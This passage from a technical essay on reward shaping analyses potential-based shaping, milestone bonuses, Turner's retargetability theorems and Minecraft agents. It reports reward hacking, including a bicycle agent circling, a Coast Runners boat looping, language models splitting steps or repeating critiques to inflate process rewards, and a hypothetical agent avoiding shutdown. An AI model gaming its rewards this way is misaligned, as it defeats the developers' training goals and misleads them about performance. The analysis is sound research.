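where Q stands for the shaped learner's current estimates. For the shaped learner, the two potentials come from the payment. For the other, they come from its higher initial estimates at s′ and s. Both therefore make the same change again, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it has no effect on a rule that compares actions with one another, and the two learners behave identically.

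The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against extending the proof to neural networks without qualification.

Ng and colleagues suggest choosing potentials close to the best return available from each state. In the corridor with the reward on F2, that is 1 at every fork and in the room. A right turn then gives a reward of 0 and a wrong turn gives −1, so a learner that starts from estimates of 0 never repeats a wrong turn and reaches the room after at most 20 failed episodes. Designers could choose this potential without knowing any of the turns. By the equivalence, they could instead add no rewards and start every estimate at 1. More generally, Wiewiora notes that finding a goal can take exponentially long when initial estimates are too low, but takes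 polynomial time when they are optimistic and actions have predictable results.

The initial estimates can also cancel the effect. If the potential is 1 and the estimates start at −1, the agent behaves like an unshaped learner whose estimates start at 0, and again needs about a million episodes.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observed much the same problem in a 25-by-25 grid. They used the best possible potential, the true optimal return from each state. A learner whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, but learners that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-final state by a constant:

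Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step. If r is 0, the shift is simply −Q₀, so it removes the initial estimate and leaves the learner with the guidance in Φ. In a further grid experiment with this kind of reward, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The theorem of Ng and colleagues treats all these shifts as equivalent.

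The shift can cause problems at the end of an episode, because final states must keep a potential of 0. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the formula lowers all other potentials by 20, so ending an episode anywhere gives the agent about 20 in extra reward. In some of Müller and Kudenko's runs, the agent kept returning to a place where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode. The method worked better in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The recommended shift of b = 1 produced the best policies there, and b = 0 was the only other setting that solved the task reliably.

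Discounting can also weaken the guidance. With γ = 0.9 and the original potential of k/20, the shaping reward for another right turn after k right turns in the corridor is (0.9 − 0.1k)/20. This reward is zero at the tenth fork and negative from the eleventh onwards. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to potentials that rise in small steps, and use potentials that grow exponentially instead.

### Measuring the amount of shaping

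Turner's claim compares training processes by how much shaping they need. "How much" could mean the size of the bonuses, the number of states that carry a signal, how much knowledge designers supply, or how much training the shaping saves.

The size of the potentials is a poor measure of how much shaping a distant state needs. If the designers multiplied every potential in the corridor by ten, right turns would still be rewarded and wrong turns beyond the first fork would still be penalized, so the learner would reach the room after the same number of failures. Overly large potentials cause a different problem. Picking F2 would at first appear to bring a loss of 9, and the learner would try the other outcomes before returning to it. For tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko calculate that potentials should span a range of no more than 1.

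The number and position of the signals matter more. Suppose the designers pay a small milestone bonus after the tenth right turn and never take it back. Random turning earns it about once in 1,024 episodes, and a learner that has mastered the first ten forks needs about 1,024 more episodes to get through the rest. This one bonus cuts the search from a million episodes to about 2,000, not counting the time needed to master each stretch. The same bonus placed after the first fork would only halve the search. Three evenly spaced milestones would cut the search to about 130 episodes.

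*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) proves that milestone bonuses save computation when an agent can pass each milestone only once per episode. But if there are several routes, the agent may miss the shortest. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that milestone bonuses can change which routes an agent prefers, even if it can collect each bonus only once.

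The knowledge that shaping requires is harder to count. A potential of 1 everywhere requires knowing only the best possible return. A potential of k/20 requires a counter for the forks and the belief that later forks are better. A full list of the correct turns contains 20 bits of information. With either of the first two potentials, the learner already reaches the room after at most about 20 failures on average, so the list could prevent very few more.

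The knowledge need not come from the designers either. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) builds the potential from the agent's own value estimates, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives the potential from a model trained on images and text. These potentials change during training, but Bahrpeyma explains that the shaping rewards still cancel if each one uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives.

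For Turner's purposes, it also matters how much of the shaping the designers would have to replace when the reward moves. The potential k/20 leads to the room and favours none of the three outcomes there, so it works equally well for F1, F2 and F3. It also does little harm if the reward moves to N, since a wrong turn then yields 1 − k/20, which is always positive. A bonus for picking F2 would be much smaller in total, but the designers would have to change it for every other target.

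The most direct measure of shaping is how much training it saves, but this depends on the learner as much as on the shaping. The potential k/20 saves about a million episodes for a learner whose estimates start at 0, but can save at most 20 for a learner whose estimates start at 1.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a similar comparison for a chain whose length depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Without shaping or an exploration bonus, the expected amount of training is at least 2ⁿ − 1, with n = n₁. With the bonus alone, it is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and with both, it is at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If n₁ and n₂ are both 10, the three amounts are at least 1,023, exactly 220 and at most 22. The shaping here is learned from the agent's own successes, so it cannot help the agent reach the first one, but it yields the optimal policy immediately after that episode.

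### What shaping saves a learner that already explores

Random turning is such a bad way to explore that it makes shaping look very valuable. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how much shaping helps a learner that explores deliberately. They started with UCBVI, an algorithm that gives bonuses for rarely tried actions and plans with the data it has recorded. They added a rough guess Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state, and a factor β chosen so that the true value is never above βṼ(s). Their algorithm uses the guess to scale the exploration bonus, so that the learner is less drawn to unpromising states, and to cap the learner's own value estimates at βṼ(s).

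The cap lets the learner rule out entire regions. If an action falls short of the best available return by at least Δ even at the highest value the cap permits, the learner abandons it after on the order of (βṼmax/Δ)² tries, where Ṽmax is the highest guess. The learner also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Leaving aside logarithms and slower-growing terms, their bound is proportional to

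HβṼmax × √(S′AT),

where H is the length of an episode, A is the number of actions and S′ is the number of states that the guess could not rule out. A standard bound for UCBVI has all S states in place of S′, and H² in place of HβṼmax. A guess that rules out three quarters of the states therefore halves the bound even if nothing else changes.

Their simulations followed this pattern. Shaping helped only a little in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, because all exploration already led the same way. It helped much more when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left, because the agent could ignore the right half. The guess didn't have to be very accurate. β values of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, but much larger values slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

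The 20-fork corridor resembles their single corridor. A wrong turn ends the episode, so there are no states beyond it to rule out, and a learner that explores deliberately should gain little from a good guess. If each wrong turn led into a side maze with 100 states, a good guess could spare the learner from exploring 2,000 states, but it would also make the learner harder to redirect. If the designers later moved the reward into a side maze and kept the old guess, the cap would be too low there, and the learner might avoid that maze.

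Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, replace the designers' guess with upper and lower limits computed from recorded episodes. In small simulated environments, their method had substantially lower regret than both UCBVI and earlier shaping methods. Their guarantee assumes that the policy that produced the recordings visited every state with at least some minimum probability, so for the far end of the corridor they would need recordings from an agent that had already reached it.

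### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a practical comparison, because researchers have spent years training agents to find diamonds in it. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks. Before getting a diamond, the player usually has to get eleven other items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe. Diamonds are deep underground and can only be mined with an iron pickaxe or better.

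The table compares four attempts. The MineRL competition of 2019 invited teams to train agents with limited practice and a large set of human recordings. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) learned to imitate online videos before reinforcement learning began. DreamerV3 (2023) and Dreamer 4 (2025), both from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practise inside a learned simulation of the game, which DreamerV3 builds from its own play and Dreamer 4 from human recordings.

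| System | Rewards along the way | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL 2019 entries | 1 for a log, rising to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond | 60 million recorded steps | No diamond |
| VPT | A reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 2,000 hours with recorded key presses | A diamond in about 20% of ten-minute episodes |
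| DreamerV3 | 1 for each of the twelve items, once per episode | None | Every run found a diamond within 100 million steps |
| Dreamer 4 | Intermediate items as separate tasks | About 2,500 hours of play | A diamond in 0.7% of hour-long episodes |

The results are not directly comparable. VPT and Dreamer 4 used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, while DreamerV3 could craft items with single commands and broke blocks faster than a human player can. Dreamer 4 also did not train in the real game before its evaluation.

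Milestone rewards were not enough on their own. When OpenAI gave VPT's item rewards to a network with no video training, the network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Training on human data let the agent reach the first milestones, and it then progressed further by learning from the milestone rewards. DreamerV3 replaced the human data with a better learner, as Turner's argument would suggest. But it still received a reward for every intermediate item, and none of the four systems learned from a reward for the diamond alone.

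Most of these milestones would also work for other targets. Mining gold or redstone also requires an iron pickaxe, so designers targeting either one could keep the first eleven rewards and change only the last.

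## When shaping makes a means into an end

In the 20-fork corridor, a bonus of 0.05 that the agent keeps for each correct turn is harmless while the task reward is on F2. Suppose the designers move the task reward to N and leave the bonuses in place. A wrong turn at the first fork earns 1. An agent that makes 19 correct turns before its wrong one also ends at N, but it earns 19 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.95, the highest return available. The designers meant the bonus to help a learner find the room, but it has become an end in itself, and the best policy is now to make the correct turn at every fork except the last.

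The agent loses nothing by taking the detour here because rewards are not discounted and N gives the same reward however late the agent arrives. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces N's value by a tenth, so any bonus above 0.1 makes the full detour worthwhile, even though N has lost 86% of its value by the end. A bonus above 1 would lead the agent to skip N and enter the room.

Right turns are instrumental for the three reward functions that favour a far outcome. Under the fourth reward function, the agent makes 19 right turns, and someone who watched only its first 19 moves would probably guess that the reward was in the room.

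### The bicycle that rode in circles

The corridor limits the damage because an agent can pass each fork only once per episode. In many other tasks, an agent can go back and earn the same bonus again. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes from their paper, the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

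Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with the goal at the end. Each move along the row earns −1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designers add 3 for every forward move along the row, a step forward and a step back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 in total. The agent can repeat this forever, so it does better by never reaching the goal. Klassen then gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3, so the round trip earns −2, as it did before the designers added anything.

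In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) states the general rule that, in undiscounted tasks, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. In one of Parr's examples, a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball and a larger reward for scoring may learn to vibrate against the ball and never shoot. DeepMind (2020) gives a similar example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track made circling earn more reward than finishing the race.

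### How small an error can be

In these examples, the designers rewarded the wrong thing too heavily. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that in some environments even a very small bonus can produce the worst possible policy. They call a goal terminal if people want it for its own sake, and instrumental if people want it only as a means.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The task never ends, and a policy's score is its average reward per step.

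With ε = 1/100 and M = 100, a policy that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible score. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the designers get every reward right except the one at the instrumental goal, which they set to M/20, or 5. Staying there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The best policy under the mistaken rewards therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true score is −1. The terminal goal's reward is still 20 times as large, but the agent can collect it only about once every 102 steps. Any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect.

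Marklund and colleagues define the error in terms of the value of each state, V(s). This is the total reward, over and above the long-run average, that an agent can expect if it starts in s and acts optimally. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the true reward r with value if, after rescaling by a positive constant c and shifting by a constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the learner treats value as if it were reward.

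If the value of the common state is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. The instrumental goal is worth nearly as much as the terminal goal because it is one step away, but it has the lowest reward of the three states, so a small share of its value outweighs its reward. With β = 3%, the mistaken reward there is about 1.9 per step, compared with about 1.0 per step for a full round. The threshold for β is just over 2%. For small ε and large M, it is roughly ε + 1/M, so a smaller error is enough to ruin the policy when the true reward is rarer and larger.

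The theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that is optimal for the mistaken rewards has a true score of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 10% means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These thresholds are cautious, since M = 100 was enough for a β of 3%.

This happens because the environment limits how often the agent can visit the high-reward state, the terminal goal, but lets it stay in, or keep returning to, a state with a high value and a poor reward. Even a policy that takes the right route reaches the goal only about once in 102 steps, so better exploration would not help.

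Value is harmless when designers use it as a potential, which rewards the agent for changes in value. Conflation instead rewards the agent for every step it spends in a valuable state. In the three-state example, the shaping reward from a potential would be about 97 for entering the instrumental goal, 2 for going on to the terminal goal and −99 for returning to the common state. These rewards add up to zero. The agent would get no shaping reward for staying at the instrumental goal, so its reward there would remain −1.

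The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in many larger environments with these two features, but they leave the proof to later work. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a mistaken reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Rewards learned from human choices

A reward function can conflate means with ends even if no designer deliberately adds a bonus. Developers often show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total.

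However, people also look ahead when they compare clips. In an example from *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a robot crosses a grid towards a treasure, and only the treasure has a reward. Under the usual method, people should have no preference between two clips in which the robot never reaches the treasure. But they would prefer the clip in which it gets closer, and the method can fit that preference only by assigning rewards to the squares along the way.

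Marklund and colleagues prove that the conflation of reward and value can be complete when people judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. If every comparison covers a single step from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited, then the learned reward function equals value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/100, this reward function produces the worst policy for any M above about 1.01, which covers almost every case in which the terminal goal is worth reaching. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

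Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder on the way to the key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues explain this by noting that finishing the level ends the game and stops all further reward, while the agent can stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A video of the run shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs, which fits their explanation but does not establish how large the error in the learned reward function was.

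They also describe a hypothetical agent whose terminal goal is to shut down. If it earns a small reward for each step towards shutting down, it may earn the most by continuing to take such steps and never finishing. This agent would stay active because of a single misplaced reward, whereas Pac-Man stays alive because most outcomes are reachable only that way. A policy that avoids shutdown is therefore not by itself evidence of the reasoning behind Turner's claim.

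### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train them further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where a reward for the correct final answer is sparse. To give denser feedback, some developers use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. A good step is a means to a correct answer, like a right turn in the corridor. If the language model keeps the scores for its steps, it can earn reward by producing steps instead of answers.

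Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed this with the standard way of assigning credit, which credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. In one of their training examples, a model wrote three planning steps, which scored 2.71 in total, and six solution steps, several of them wrong, which scored −0.17. The whole attempt therefore scored 2.54 despite its serious errors. Training on such sums made planning more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, and the model learned to write plans without solving the problem.

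Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step and extra good steps add nothing. Training with sums collapsed at the start, but models trained with minimums performed about as well as models rewarded for correct final answers, in about 30% of the training steps. Their best model also received rewards for verified answers on a tenth of the training problems. Cheng and colleagues still had to deal with models that exploited the minimum by writing only one step or none.

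In another experiment, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) based 60% of the reward on the process reward model's final verdict on a solution and 40% on the share of steps it marked correct. The language model began to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one of a solution's five steps is wrong, the step share contributes 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 to the reward. Splitting the four correct steps into 20 raises this to 0.4 × 20/21 = 0.38 without fixing the mistake.

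The training reward rose steadily, but this design had the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Rewarding only the verdict gave an average of 41.1% on three mathematics tests. The best design averaged 44.0% and used the step marks only to decide which steps shared the credit or blame for the verdict. It also led to inflated step counts unless Rahman and colleagues added a penalty. Under another design, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step. Step marks can therefore help, but each way of turning them into rewards gave the model an incentive to divide up its solutions in a particular way.

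The same thing can happen late in training, after a period of apparent progress. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques and earned a process reward when they resembled human ones. As training continued, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The fix was to have the scoring model check for repeated arguments first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly subtracts 0.3 when a model loops without reaching the exact answer, because models tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit.

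*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping, with the share of valid steps as an example of a potential. This holds only if the model is rewarded for the change in that share after each step and the sum of those rewards is subtracted at the end. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues omitted this subtraction. With it, the total reward for each solution would have depended only on the verdict. Their training method compares these totals across solutions, so potential-based shaping would have prevented the inflated step counts by cancelling the extra feedback entirely.

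### Why strong bonuses mislead, and what can be done

An agent may need strong shaping to reach a distant state, particularly if the steps toward it are penalized. Suppose each right turn in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.02 and the task reward is on F2. A learner that has not yet found F2 receives only the penalties and soon avoids right turns. A bonus has to exceed 0.02 per turn to keep it moving toward F2, so the designers give 0.03 and let the agent keep it.

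If they then move the task reward to N, the best policy for the task is to turn wrong at once, for a return of 1. With the bonus, however, each right turn yields a net 0.01, so the agent does best by making 19 of them first. Its return is then 1.19 with the bonuses but only 0.62 without them. No size of bonus avoids this, because any bonus that outweighs the cost of a right turn also makes the detour worthwhile. A higher cost requires a larger bonus and makes the detour lose more task return. At a cost of 0.04 per turn, the task return would fall to 0.24.

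A potential that rises by 0.03 with each right turn would give a Q-learning agent the same initial incentive, and the agent would lose all of that added reward at the end of the episode. With the task reward on N, turning wrong immediately would remain the best policy. But Parr notes that a poorly chosen potential slows learning and wastes exploration.

To use potentials, designers must also know which part of the reward is shaping. In a reward function learned from human choices, the two parts are mixed into one number. Van Roy describes a method that fits a reward function and a value function to the choices at the same time, and judges each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. This addresses the source of the conflation, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example even a little remaining conflation is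 enough to cause harm.

In experiments, Knox and colleagues rewarded each action according to how it compared with the best action in the same state. If the comparison is exact, the best policies stay the same. But when the learned rewards were only approximately right, agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

Designers can also give each bonus only once per episode, as DreamerV3's did in Minecraft. This would stop the bicycle agent from gaining reward by riding in circles, but it would not stop the detour in the corridor, where the agent already collects each bonus only once. Designers can penalize particular tricks too, but Marklund and colleagues argue that after each such fix, the agent may find another instrumental goal that needs its own fix.

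Designers can also use the bonus during the search and leave it out of the final training, as Mhammedi and Cohan did with their simulated robotic hand. The final policies then received no reward merely for touching an object. This works if the designers can save successful sequences from the search and train a new policy on them.

When one learner does both, the designers can fade the bonus out during training. Animal trainers similarly reward a dog first for entering the closet, then only for picking up the slippers, and finally only for bringing them. Parr questions whether constantly adjusting rewards this way is practical with algorithms. If the bonus fades too early, the learner loses that guidance before it has found the distant reward.

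If the bonus fades late, the learner may already have a habit that it no longer has a reason to test. In the corridor with costs and the reward on N, a learner that makes 19 right turns earns 0.62. It could earn 1, but it would discover this only by trying a wrong turn at the first fork, which by then it may do only once in 10,000 episodes. Without the costs, both routes earn exactly 1 once the bonus is gone, so the learner could go on making 19 right turns indefinitely, and the designers could not tell from its return.

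## For which reward functions the trained behaviour follows the reward

When a trained policy ends at N, the near outcome in the corridor, we have to rearrange the rewards and train again to see where else the training process can lead. Turner and Tadepalli's theory compares the number of rearrangements for which a process ends in one set of outcomes with the number for which it ends in another. Turner's claim about reward shaping is about how these numbers change when a learner needs less help.

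### Orbits and majorities

An orbit is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which outcomes get which values. In the Pac-Man example, the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple form one orbit. The corridor's four outcomes can be permuted in 24 ways. Three of the values are 0, and swapping zeros changes nothing, so the orbit contains only the corridor's four reward functions.

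Now take two sets of outcomes, A and B. In the corridor, A contains only N, and B contains the three far outcomes. Let f(A | R) be the probability that a policy trained on the reward function R ends in A. This covers both the luck of the training run and any chance events when the finished policy acts. A reward function favours B if f(B | R) is greater than f(A | R), and it favours A if f(B | R) is smaller. In Turner and Tadepalli's sense, B wins for most reward functions, by a factor of n, if in every orbit

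(number favouring B) ≥ n × (number favouring A).

Ties count on neither side of the inequality. This matters for an agent that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least some threshold, which economists call a satisficer. With a threshold of 3, Pac-Man survives for certain if death is worth 0. If death is worth 5 or 10, then death and one fruit both pass the threshold, and he dies half the time. Survival is more likely than death for only two of the six reward functions, and the other four are ties. Death is never more likely than survival, so the inequality holds for every n, even though "most" here refers to a minority of the orbit. The inequality does guarantee that B is at least as likely as A for a share of n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

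A process is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every reward function that favours A into one that favours B. It is multiply retargetable, with factor n, if n different permutations each do this and two further conditions hold. First, the permuted reward functions must belong to the set under consideration, which may exclude reward functions that designers would never write. Second, no two of the permutations may produce the same reward function, even when applied to different reward functions.

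### The counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli prove (Theorem 3.6) that if a process is retargetable from A to B with factor n, then the reward functions for which it favours B over A outnumber those for which it favours A by at least n to one.

Suppose that m reward functions in an orbit favour A. Applying one of the n permutations to them gives m reward functions that favour B, because a permutation never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each of the other permutations also gives m, and no reward function appears in more than one of these batches, so at least n × m members of the orbit favour B.

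In the corridor, an ideal agent ends at N only if the reward is on N, so m is 1. Swapping the reward of N with that of F1, F2 or F3 gives three different reward functions, and the agent goes far under each, so the factor is 3.

The proof does not depend on any facts about learning or even rewards. Turner and Tadepalli also apply it to an agent that has a setting from 1 to 6 and dies only if the setting is 1. Showing that a given process meets the proof's conditions is the difficult part.

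Counting options is not always enough for this. Suppose the room at the end of a corridor has two buttons. One leads to F1 with probability 0.7 and to F2 with probability 0.3, and the other reverses these probabilities. The room now contains two options, and there is one outside it. If the values are 10, 5 and 0, an ideal agent enters the room for four of the six reward functions, because a button can yield an average of 7, which is more than 5. If the values are 10, 8 and 0, it enters for only two of the six, because it prefers a certain 8 to an average of 7. Turner gave a counterexample of this form. The theorems for ideal agents therefore require B to contain n copies of A, meaning that relabelling outcomes turns the options in A into n separate groups of options in B. The example does not meet this condition, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn a certain outcome into a 70–30 gamble.

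### Turner's criterion for training

In 2021, Turner proposed a condition that applies directly to training processes. Take a set of reward functions that contains every permutation of each of its members, and suppose that B contains n copies of A. For each relabelling φ that turns A into one of its copies, and for every reward function R in the set, the criterion requires

f(A | R) ≤ f(φA | φR).

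Suppose, for example, that φ swaps N and F1. After the designers swap the rewards of these outcomes, training must be at least as likely to produce a policy that ends at F1 as it was to produce one that ends at N before the swap. Turner concluded that if this condition holds, B wins for most reward functions by a factor of n.

Turner checked the criterion on the small problem with candy, chocolate and a hug, each one action away. A Q-learning agent takes 100 steps and picks a different action at random with probability ε. It learns the rewarded action with probability 1 − (2/3)(1 − ε/2)⁹⁹, which is 99.6% for ε = 0.1. This probability is the same whichever action the designers reward, so both sides of the inequality are equal. If A is the candy and B is the other two outcomes, trained policies usually end in B for two of the three reward functions.

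If only two of a trillion actions lead to the chocolate, moving the reward from the candy to the chocolate makes success go from nearly certain to nearly impossible, so the criterion fails. It holds when the reward moves from the chocolate to the candy, because success only has to be at least as likely after the swap as before. A bias towards B is therefore harmless. The criterion is hard to meet when the outcomes in B are harder to reach than those in A, which is the case Turner's argument is about.

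Theorem 3.6 requires less than the 2021 criterion. Suppose that when the reward is on N, training ends at N with probability 0.99, and that when the reward is on a far outcome, training ends at that outcome with probability 0.6. The process doesn't meet the criterion, since 0.6 is less than 0.99. But each swap makes a far outcome more likely than N, so the process is retargetable with factor 3.

In another respect, the 2021 criterion is too weak. Suppose A contains N, B contains F1 and F2, and a fourth outcome, Z, belongs to neither. Assigning four different reward values to these outcomes gives 24 reward functions. These can be divided into two halves of 12 so that swapping any two values turns a reward function from one half into one from the other. For one half, training ends at N with probability 0.4 and otherwise at Z. For the other half, it ends at F1 and F2 with probability 0.4 each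 and otherwise at Z. The criterion holds for both swaps (N with F1 and N with F2), so twice as many reward functions should favour B as favour A, but 12 favour each. Turner and Tadepalli later gave a similar example and added a condition that excludes such cases. Here, it would require that swapping the rewards of N and F1 not make F2 less likely. The problem affects only factors of 2 or more, and it does not arise in the corridor because every episode there ends in A or B.

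### Where shaping enters

In these formulas, R is the task reward. Shaping is part of the training process, along with the learning algorithm, the number of episodes and the designers' rule for choosing shaping rewards. So f(F1 | R) is the probability that training ends at F1 when the task reward is R and the designers add whatever shaping they would choose for R.

Turner wrote that if an agent needs less shaping to get to hard-to-reach states, "the training criterion will hold for larger sets of reward functions". The criterion has to hold for every permuted version of a reward function, so it fails if the shaping helps with one version but not another. Turner therefore asks whether the shaping is at least as helpful for the permuted versions as for the original. F1 and F2 are equally hard to find, so equal help is enough. But N takes no shaping to find and F1 may take a lot, so the shaping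 for F1 has to make up for the entire difference in difficulty.

The table shows where four training processes usually end in the corridor.

| Training process | Reward on N | Reward on F1 | Reward on F2 | Reward on F3 | Goes far for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reach, no shaping | N | F1 | F2 | F3 | 3 of 4 |
| Random turning, no shaping | N | N | N | N | 0 of 4 |
| Random turning, shaping written only for F1 | N | F1 | N | N | 1 of 4 |
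| Q-learning, shaping that leads to the room | N | F1 | F2 | F3 | 3 of 4 |

The full-reach learner could be one with a visit-count bonus. The second learner turns at random until it first receives a reward and then repeats what it did. In 10,000 episodes, it has about a 0.3% chance of finding any particular far outcome.

In the third process, the designers work out the correct turns and reward them when they want the agent to reach F1, but add nothing for any other target. The last process uses the potential k/20 after k right turns, which works for all four reward functions.

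The first and last rows are identical because the criterion depends only on results, which are the same whether a learner needs no help or gets equally good help for every target. Needing less help only changes how much the designers have to write.

The set of reward functions for which redirection works can grow in two ways, one of which is within an orbit. The 2021 criterion applies only to complete orbits, so the third process fails it. Turner and Tadepalli's definition also allows smaller sets, and under it the third process is retargetable with factor 1 over the two reward functions that reward N and F1. If the designers also write shaping for F2, the set grows to three reward functions and the factor rises to 2. If they add shaping for F3, the set becomes the whole orbit and the factor rises to 3.

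The set can also grow by further orbits. If one outcome is worth 1, another 0.5 and the remaining two 0, there are 12 reward functions. A full-reach learner ends at N only for the three in which N is worth 1, and goes far for the other nine. The Q-learner with the potential k/20 also nearly always stays at N when N is worth 0.5, so it goes far for only six. It always picks the action with the highest estimate, and it repeats a wrong turn in the first half of the corridor because the turn yields a positive reward even after the shaping reward is subtracted. The full-reach learner therefore meets the criterion on both orbits, but the Q-learner meets it only on the original one.

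Longer training can replace shaping. The learner that turns at random has a 50% chance of finding a particular far outcome within about 2.2 million episodes. With more training than that, it reaches a far outcome for three of the four reward functions, and the second row of the table matches the first. The number of reward functions for which a process can be redirected therefore depends on the learner, the shaping and the training budget.

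### Ties, zeros and discounting

Permuting an all-zero reward function leaves it unchanged, so its orbit contains only itself. If the agent tends to stay near the start when it receives no reward, no permutation can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a process with this tendency can't be even simply retargetable over a set that includes the all-zero function, and they exclude that function from their analysis of trained policies. The exclusion limits the theory only slightly, since designers would rarely train an agent on zeros.

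Ties among good outcomes are a more practical problem. Suppose three of the four outcomes in the corridor are worth 1 and the other is worth 0. There are again four reward functions, and N is worth 1 in three of them. An ideal agent that breaks ties at random favours the far outcomes for all four reward functions, since at least two of the outcomes it chooses among are always far. A learner that settles for the first reward it finds ends at N for three of the four. Both follow optimal policies. Better exploration wouldn't necessarily change the learner's behaviour, because it loses no reward by staying at N.

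Discounting can break such a tie. With γ = 0.999, N is the only optimal choice whenever it is worth 1, so even an ideal agent chooses a far outcome for just one of the four. With γ = 0.9, a far outcome keeps only 12% of its value. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the best far outcome has a discounted value of at most 0.49 and N is worth at least 1, so the optimal policy ends at N for all 24 reward functions. A learner may therefore know the way to every outcome and still go to the nearest one. Wide reach leads to far outcomes under most reward functions only if the rewards there are large enough to outweigh the delay.

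### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

In a larger example, Turner and Tadepalli replace the score in Montezuma's Revenge with a reward at the end of the episode that depends only on which items the player holds. Keys, swords, torches and amulets each have a fixed weight, and permuting the weights gives an orbit of up to 24 reward functions. The only item in the first room is a key. They ask for how many of these reward functions the trained policy leaves that room.

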